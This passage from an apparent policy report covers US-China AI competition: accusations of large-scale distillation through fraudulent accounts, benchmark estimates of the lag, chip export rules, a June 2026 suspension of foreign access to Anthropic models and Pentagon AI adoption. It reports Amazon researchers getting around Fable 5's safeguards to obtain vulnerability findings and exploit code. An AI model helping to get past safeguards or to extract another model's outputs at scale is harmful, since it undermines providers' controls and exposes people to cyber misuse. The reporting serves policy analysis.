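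Better algorithms, better data and distillation can all contribute to such savings, so the routes overlap. The savings let a follower afford an older level of ability, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap with the leader, who can spend the same savings on a more capable model.

### The dispute over distillation

American complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the legal site Just Security. The first detailed numbers came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which companies routinely use on their own models,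 but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

The US government made similar accusations in a White House memo in April. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies allege these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 and that the Chinese government was likely aware. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists how each company disguised its requests and which models it targeted. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling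 distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

This evidence shows more clearly that companies collected answers than how much the answers helped them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how large a role distillation plays in Chinese AI. The accusers also have a commercial or political interest in how large that role is judged to be.

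The Reuters investigation provides some independent evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Researchers at Alibaba, for example, openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. But these papers mostly concern smaller models and don't show how Moonshot built Kimi K3.

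Chinese officials gave their fullest known reply to the accusations at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited by Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations, TechRadar reports. In September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

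Beijing encourages distillation in general. In January 2026, eight agencies published a manufacturing policy package that supports it as a way to make AI cheaper for factories. But Reuters found no government document that instructs companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, so they apparently consider the boundary unclear.

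An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered just as much. Epoch's essay presents distillation as the most convincing single explanation of how companies with little computing power keep up, with a guess that it reduces the computing they need severalfold.

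American companies would find it hard to stop the practice completely. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. A developer could also avoid using fake accounts by buying records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers much harder to stop.

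### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of the lag compare different models on different tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek gave its own estimate in a technical report, which Lawfare quotes. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites the figures from Stanford's annual AI Index.

| What was compared | Test | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
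| Open-weight and closed models, earlier estimate | Epoch's index | 3 months, about 7 points | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months, 8 points | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | CAISI's own selection | About 8 months | CAISI |
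| DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | DeepSeek's estimate | 3 to 6 months | Lawfare |
| Best Chinese and American models | Arena's user votes | 2.7 percent, down from 17 in 2023 | Elbaum, citing Stanford |

Open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open but American, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed. The open model that eventually matched GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3, was also American. When the best open model is American, the open-weight lag can be short even if China is far behind. The four-month and seven-month averages also cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other.

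The increase from three months to four is hard to interpret because Epoch has revised its scores. Epoch originally said a seven-point gap was similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the newer data those two models are less than three points apart.

Epoch's index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a four-month lag equals a gap of about five points (14.5 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.8). The average gap Epoch measured is eight points, or six to seven months of progress at that pace.

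One likely reason for the mismatch is that models improve in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that was at least as good. On 20 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by this measure, counting from Gemini 3 Pro, and scored about six points below the best American model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost eight points but left the lag at five months.

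The choice of benchmark can matter even more. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which are harder for a developer to train for. On one mathematics test, V4 scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99, so there was hardly any room for a gap. On PortBench, a private test of translating code between programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

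CAISI combines the test results using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's published scale, each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one public test.

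*How far behind are open models?* also concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be spurious, because testers often run open models through outside providers that can degrade their performance. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that companies' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between Chinese and American companies. Exaggeration by Chinese companies in particular is therefore not a good explanation.

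Recent lags on more specialised tasks are similar or longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026 and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

The Arena percentages are easy to misread because they compare ratings, which Arena calculates from its users' blind votes. If the best American model has a rating of 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer in roughly 56 percent of direct comparisons. With a gap of 17 percent, they would prefer it in about 81 percent. The Chinese model has clearly become a close substitute for everyday questions, but such votes are weak evidence of how it performs on long and difficult tasks, where most users couldn't judge the answer.

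The gap may no longer be shrinking. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the previous edition of Stanford's report as showing that it fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If both editions use the same measure, the American lead has grown slightly since then.

All these methods measure the lag from the date a model was announced or released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so counting from the announcement makes the lag four months longer. A company may also use a model internally for months before announcing it. The lag behind the best American model, released or not, is therefore probably longer than any figure in the table.

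### Chips and the rule of 16 November 2026

The best reason to expect the American lead to last is the country's advantage in computing power. Elbaum estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15 percent. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and it also controls the equipment needed to make them.

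DeepSeek's experience with V4 suggests that the restrictions matter. According to Lawfare, the company tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, then went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. It still uses Huawei chips to run the finished model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two obstacles for Chinese chips, the cost of making them without the best equipment and their unreliable software. Neither obstacle rules out training on Chinese chips, since Meituan reportedly trained its June 2026 model entirely on them.

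Chinese companies have obtained smuggled American chips and rented others abroad. The Commerce Department restricted the renting with a rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed in foreign data centres. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, because buyers might pass the chips on.

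The rule tightens Washington's control of computing, though officials will consider licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department also used the rule to rescind the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed an export control on the weights of advanced models.

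The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, a rough calculation from Epoch's estimates of training compute suggests that 750 chips would need a little over seven months to train Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to train GPT-5. A Chinese company could therefore still train a modest model on rented chips without triggering the rule, but it couldn't keep up with the frontier that way.

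By the same calculation, distillation needs far less computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 32-billion-parameter student model on four billion tokens of a teacher model's answers takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. 750 chips could perform these in under an hour, and no plausible limit on chips could prevent that. To that extent, Elbaum is right that distillation makes export controls insufficient to preserve a strategic lead.

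But that hour of training only improves a student model that someone has already built at much greater expense. Chip controls still affect the cost of the original model, the experiments, the trial-and-error training that comes later, and the number of people who can use the result. If distillation cuts the computing a company needs by a factor of three, a company with a tenfold disadvantage in computing power is still more than threefold behind. The former Alibaba engineer's explanation suggests that the controls are partly why distillation is so popular, since it appeals most to developers who are short of computing power.

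Elbaum infers that distillation must account for much of China's progress, because Chinese companies lacked the computing to discover frontier capabilities from scratch. He may be underestimating the other routes, which also save computing. Either way, a company that depends on distilling another company's models has trouble surpassing them, and the Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work.

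American companies can also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which leaves rivals with older ones to copy. Epoch's essay predicts that AI will speed up AI research over the next few years, and this would most help the companies that can run the most copies of the best models. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. If it widens first among models that companies use only internally, public rankings will be slow to show it.

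## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

The American government can also decide who may use the strongest American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

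### The order and its legal basis

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

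Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence for any foreign access "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

He relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

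The department had never used these powers in this way. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server was not an export, provided no code or technology was transferred. A bill to let the department regulate such access was still before Congress, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked the authority. The order also applied to citizens of every country, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns only certain countries. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order overturned.

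In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the Act's consultation and public notice requirements for new controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter the department had sent didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

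### Why Washington acted, and why it relented

Accounts conflict on the reason for the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even its own small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit.

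The administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and insisted that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risks.

Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a security researcher who saw the work and considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. It also cites a report that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distil it. This fear would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since partners already had Mythos without most of Fable's safeguards, and a flaw in those safeguards was no reason to take it away. But the report is weak evidence because it relies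 on one anonymous source.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for both their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June.

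By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power. If weaker models really could do the same things, the classifier removed little danger, and the promises may have mattered at least as much as the classifier did.

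Anthropic says the government lifted the controls, while S&P Global calls the reversal partial. The accounts probably differ because of Mythos 5. On 30 June only American organisations had regained access to it, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

Few users could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before the order. The exceptions were companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model, a risk National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out. The British MP Al Carns wrote that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but did not say which allies or how. None of these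 accounts names an armed force that had to stop an operation. Since armed forces take months or years to adopt a model, losing one for 19 days does them little harm in peacetime. It would be far more serious to lose a model that a headquarters uses every day during a war.

### Why most states rent

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey examined the case in *Sovereign by necessity* (August 2026). They argue that no country except the United States and China is credibly on the way to training frontier models independently. Companies from those two countries made all fifty of the top-ranked models.

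The entry price is high. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, compared with about five megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. A state would also need power connections that take years to build and specialist researchers, who are scarce and very well paid.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect the gap to widen because the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. They acknowledge that better algorithms have the opposite effect, halving the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's.

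These figures allow a rough calculation of how the two trends combine. Halving every eight months cuts the cost of a fixed level of ability by a factor of about 2.8 each year. A state that always spends a tenth as much as the leader would then stay about 14 months behind (ln 10 ÷ (ln 2.4 + ln 2.83) ≈ 1.2 years), but it would have to raise its budget 2.4-fold every year. With a flat budget, it would fall five to six months further behind each year. The calculation leaves out cheaper chips and distillation, which is probably one reason the best Chinese companies have stayed closer to the leader than it implies. It still supports the paper's conclusion for a state that makes one large investment and then stops.

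Renting avoids these costs but gives the customer little control. The June order also cut off customers who reached the models through other companies' cloud platforms, because it applied to Anthropic. A government can also restore access selectively and attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington.

Even when access returns, the product may have changed. The new classifier made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests than before, and Anthropic redirected those requests to an older model. A military customer that had tested the June version would have had to test the model again in July.

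Building data centres at home solves only part of the problem. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Many governments have moved their dependence from American cloud services to American chips. This is still an improvement, because a supplier can't remotely recall a chip the way it can end a subscription.

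### Assured access and a tested fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states should spend their money on being able to keep working when a supplier disappears. They recommend negotiating for continued access, as governments do for energy supplies. An agreement would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if the supplier's government breaks the agreement.

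Organisations that do critical work should meanwhile use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The state should store the weights itself and own enough computers to run them, because a foreign government can also shut down a hosting service. Staff should regularly practise switching over.

Computers to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and independent testing and trained staff would cost tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but many states that could never afford a frontier training programme could afford these sums. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Serving a whole government would take many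 more, but still a small fraction of the number in a training cluster.

The promise of access is the weak point. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves recall that Europe, despite its alliance with Washington, built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it could not be sure that the United States would always let it use GPS. The same doubt would apply to an AI agreement, and private companies with their own obligations would have to deliver the service. This makes the fallback more important, and having one also strengthens a state's negotiating position.

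Their paper is mainly about cyber defence and, as they admit, generalises from a single episode. But its advice seems to suit armed forces well, since they already plan for losing satellites and radio links. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs the Pentagon and other American national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

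### Four choices for a middle power

A middle power can use an American service, run an open-weight model at home, build something with allies or make a national model. The table has two rows for a national model because the term can mean two very different projects. The costs come from Woodward and Rogoyski, the open-weight lag comes from Epoch AI's measurements, and the other entries are judgements.

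| Choice | Cost | Delay | Dependence | Military usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American service | Usage fees | Almost none for the model itself | The supplier or Washington can end it within a day | The most capable, but risky as the only system in wartime |
| Open-weight model run at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | About four to seven months behind the frontier, plus installation | Chips and new versions come from abroad, but nobody can withdraw the copy | Works on an isolated secret network, but weaker at the hardest cyber tasks |
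| Pooled allied effort | Billions of dollars | Probably several years | Imported chips and the partners' consent | Potentially high, if partners agree on secret data and wartime priority |
| National model adapted from open weights | Under $10 million per model | Probably months | The foreign base model | Better with the national language and military terms, but no better at reasoning |
| National frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Years, while the frontier keeps moving | Imported chips | High only if it catches up |

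It makes sense for most middle powers to combine the first two options. An army could use the American service for its hardest problems and keep a domestically run model for work that must continue in a crisis, such as translating intercepts, sorting intelligence reports and drafting orders. An older model is often good enough for these tasks. Adapting it to the national language adds little to the cost.

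Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which complicates this arrangement politically. An American ally may be reluctant to run one in its headquarters, and would at least have to test it for security problems. In July there were also reports that Washington was considering restrictions on these Chinese models. If allies had to follow the restrictions, the United States would control their fallback as well as their main supply. A stored copy would still work, but a government might be unwilling to use it.

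Pooling resources appeals to several European politicians. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky suggested a consortium with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The computing power needed is daunting. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while a single American data centre, Colossus 2, already has around 550,000. A pooled effort could probably train a respectable model, but Europe would have to keep paying for new ones, and the partners would have to decide who gets priority when two of them are in a crisis.

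### Slower proliferation or more Chinese customers

One argument for closing access is that hosted models, unlike published weights, leave no copy with the user, so cutting off a hostile user ends both the misuse and the distillation, at least until the user finds another account. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* reports that American officials suspected Chinese organisations could turn American models against critical infrastructure in the United States. The best closed models also had a lead worth protecting. In the British and American tests of July, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts at recent browser-engine flaws, whereas the best closed models averaged twenty.

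In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that rivals will get around any single control, and suggested limiting access to models as well as chips. The June order did this crudely. It sorted users by nationality, so it treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence service. Anthropic also could not check users' nationality, and a hostile user could lie about it.

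Critics believe the suspension also helped China. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries may turn to Chinese ones. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading in any case.

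The first political reactions only partly support the critics. President Macron used the G7 summit in Evian to seek access for Europe through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He was asking for more American AI, at least in the short term. On 3 June, before the order, the European Commission had presented its plan to reduce dependence, so the suspension can't have caused it.

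Monthly spending on American, Chinese and locally run models, by country, before and after 12 June would be better evidence of how customers responded. American customers are a useful comparison, because they lost the same models but had less reason to fear another ban on foreigners. If foreign customers moved to open-weight models much faster than American ones did, the order probably drove some of them away. Defence ministries' contracts would be the most relevant evidence, though they will take longer to appear.

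It is harder to test whether closure slows proliferation, and the 19-day suspension was too short to show an effect. The continuing limits on Mythos are a better test. If these limits work, Chinese models should take unusually long to match Mythos in the cyber skills available only to vetted users. Open-weight models lag further behind on cyber tasks than in general, but they lag about as far on furniture assembly, which nobody restricts, so access may not be the reason. Anthropic's and OpenAI's records of blocked accounts would be more useful evidence, particularly if they showed whether the users gave up, opened new accounts or switched to an open-weight model.

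## How the American and Chinese armed forces adopt new models

A state with access to a good model still has to get it to the people who would use it in a war. The Pentagon has ordered its staff to deploy new models within 30 days of release. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has sought servers that can run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. Neither military is known to have published how long it takes to adopt a new model, so outsiders have to infer this from orders, user counts, procurement notices and the history of earlier programmes.

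### Thirty days from release to deployment

In a memo issued on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of models not behaving entirely as people intend.

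Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Buyers must treat that speed as a primary criterion when choosing a model. Deployment apparently means people can open the model on a military network. Connecting it to secret records, training staff and using it in an operation all come later, so the 30 days cover only the first part of the adoption delay.

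Hegseth also ordered a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Its targets include rules on data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring. A unit that wants a new model might ask the board to let it rely on another service's security approval instead of repeating the work. The board can't waive realistic field tests of weapons, because a statute requires them. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers, including testing, as "operational risks".

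The memo also gives an office that refuses the AI office's request for data seven days to justify the refusal, and an exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Future spending on AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help with missions.

Seven "pace-setting projects" were meant to show that the approach works. One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months, until 9 July, to hold a first demonstration with its intended users. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. A project could have held a classified demonstration without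 announcing it, so the claim about the missed deadline needs confirmation.

President Trump extended the drive to the intelligence agencies with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial products, assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, and accountability of commanders. Officials had 120 days to revise procurement so that the newest models arrive quickly from several suppliers, and to submit standard methods for testing them. They had 90 days to plan for more computing power and an AI test range, which will depend on funding from Congress.

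Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. Kane and Chaudhry agree, but they wrongly say that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. That rule comes from Hegseth's strategy, and the only 30-day limit in Trump's memorandum applies to reporting waivers. Their complaint that no office is responsible for assurance is better supported. Trump told several officials to write a joint assurance strategy, but he put none of them in charge and provided no funding.

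### What GenAI.mil's user numbers leave out

The most visible product of this policy is GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 and offers commercial AI models to the department's three million service members, civilians and contractors. Before it opened, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, the platform passed one million users within two months. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reported 1.5 million AI users in May, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported 1.7 million in July.

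The September figures for GenAI.mil contradict each other. On 22 September James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to two million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher figure.

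At least one of the two figures must be out of date or count something else, perhaps visits, because the platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. In *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Constantin (2026) called the 1.5 million "daily" users, which doesn't fit with Mazol's figure of half a million three months later. Mazol's figures are the most informative because they separate people who have tried the platform from people who rely on it, who make up about one in six of the department's personnel.

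Even an accurate count of users would be a poor measure of military strength. It would treat an officer who once asked for a set of slides the same as an analyst who works with the model all day. Users have praised the platform for writing memos, presentations and award packages, but some doubted that it could do much more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials using it to write reports to Congress. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, writes that the department made its use mandatory, so the count partly reflects compliance with that requirement.

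In September the platform still ran on an unclassified network, though Mazol said frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret ones. War planners do most of their planning on the secret networks, so the number of people using the Maven targeting system may be a better indicator of operational use for now. Harper puts that number at more than 100,000.

The addition of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil is also a rough test of the 30-day rule. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the platform but, by Harper's account, did not announce that it had been added until August, more than six months later. The supplier was new to the platform and presumably needed security approvals and a network connection. Updating a model from a supplier already on the platform may take far less time.

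Stanley told the same September conference that another obstacle is a shortage of computing power. He said the department can't put AI into everything and should choose models of the right size for each task. His advice conflicts somewhat with Hegseth's demand for the latest models everywhere. A small, older model can probably write an award citation, which would leave more computing power for analysts who need the best model.

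### Eight barriers in the Pentagon

In the August study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the barriers into eight groups. He used autonomous drones as his case and drew on his own service and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers, defence companies and academics. The table gives one of his examples for each group. The entries in the last column are judgements about how the barriers apply to a language model that a headquarters uses for planning.

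| Barrier | Example from Steckler | Effect on a model at a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power to reason quickly | Smaller, because the model runs in a data centre |
| Culture | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Large, if staff use the model only to speed up old routines |
| Bureaucracy | A programme to buy drones quickly had to use the services' existing contracts | Large, though the Barrier Removal Board can remove some of it |
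| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Smaller, because fewer jobs depend on old software |
| Industry | Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market | A shortage of computing power instead of drone parts |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter needed six years between first flight and clearance | Recurs with every new version of the model |
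| Integration | A warship's captain postponed an AI software update during combat | Large, because staff need training and new procedures |
| Oversight | Pilots waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to strike | Large when the model's advice leads to the use of force |

The cultural example, the Army's pairing of helicopters with drones, is the most revealing. After a brigade tried this in Iraq in 2006, its commander said the success rate of missions had risen from 80 percent to as much as 95. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with Apache helicopters and the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army continued the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment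 to the pairing.

The same thing could happen with AI if commanders are pressed to show high user numbers. Officers would have a reason to use a poor tool and report success, and the people in charge would be the last to learn that it didn't work. Hegseth's strategy calls for measuring mission impact as well as usage, but usage is much easier to measure.

The Replicator programme shows how an attempt to avoid bureaucracy can fail. In 2023 the Biden administration promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. To save time, officials used the armed services' existing budgets instead of asking for a new one. The services then insisted on their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. By August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them a model that costs about $100,000.

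Steckler's interviews can identify barriers but can't show how many months each one adds. He calls autonomous drones one of the hardest cases, so his examples probably overstate the delay for software. His warship example is the closest to a frontier model. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis near Yemen, a captain put off an AI-based software update that the navy already had, because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

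### Too few people to test the models

The Pentagon has cut its capacity for testing. In May 2025 it reduced the staff of its central weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could end up with new tools that fail when they matter most. The office mainly oversees tests that the services carry out, so the effect on AI models is uncertain. The testing workload grew in May 2026, when the Pentagon, after its dispute with Anthropic, increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

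General models, such as language models, also need more testing than the narrow systems the Pentagon is used to, because they perform many tasks and their suppliers change them every few months. A single test of a program that only recognises vehicles can remain valid for years, because the program stays the same until someone replaces it.

Thirty days may be too short for testing. Suppose commanders want to be 95 percent confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. Testers would need to check about 3,000 tasks and find no such error, because a model that makes one in every 1,000 tasks on average has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 40 experts can each check five tasks a day, they need 15 working days. If three quarters of them lose their jobs, the remaining ten need 60 working days, or about twelve weeks. These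 staffing figures are invented, and the calculation covers only one kind of task and assumes that the test resembles real work.

### What the PLA wants to buy

For the PLA, much of the evidence comes from procurement notices, in which military units describe what they want to buy. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation of Chinese models that draws on such records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes three of the notices:

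- In October 2024 the military wanted the GLM models of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, to run on an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
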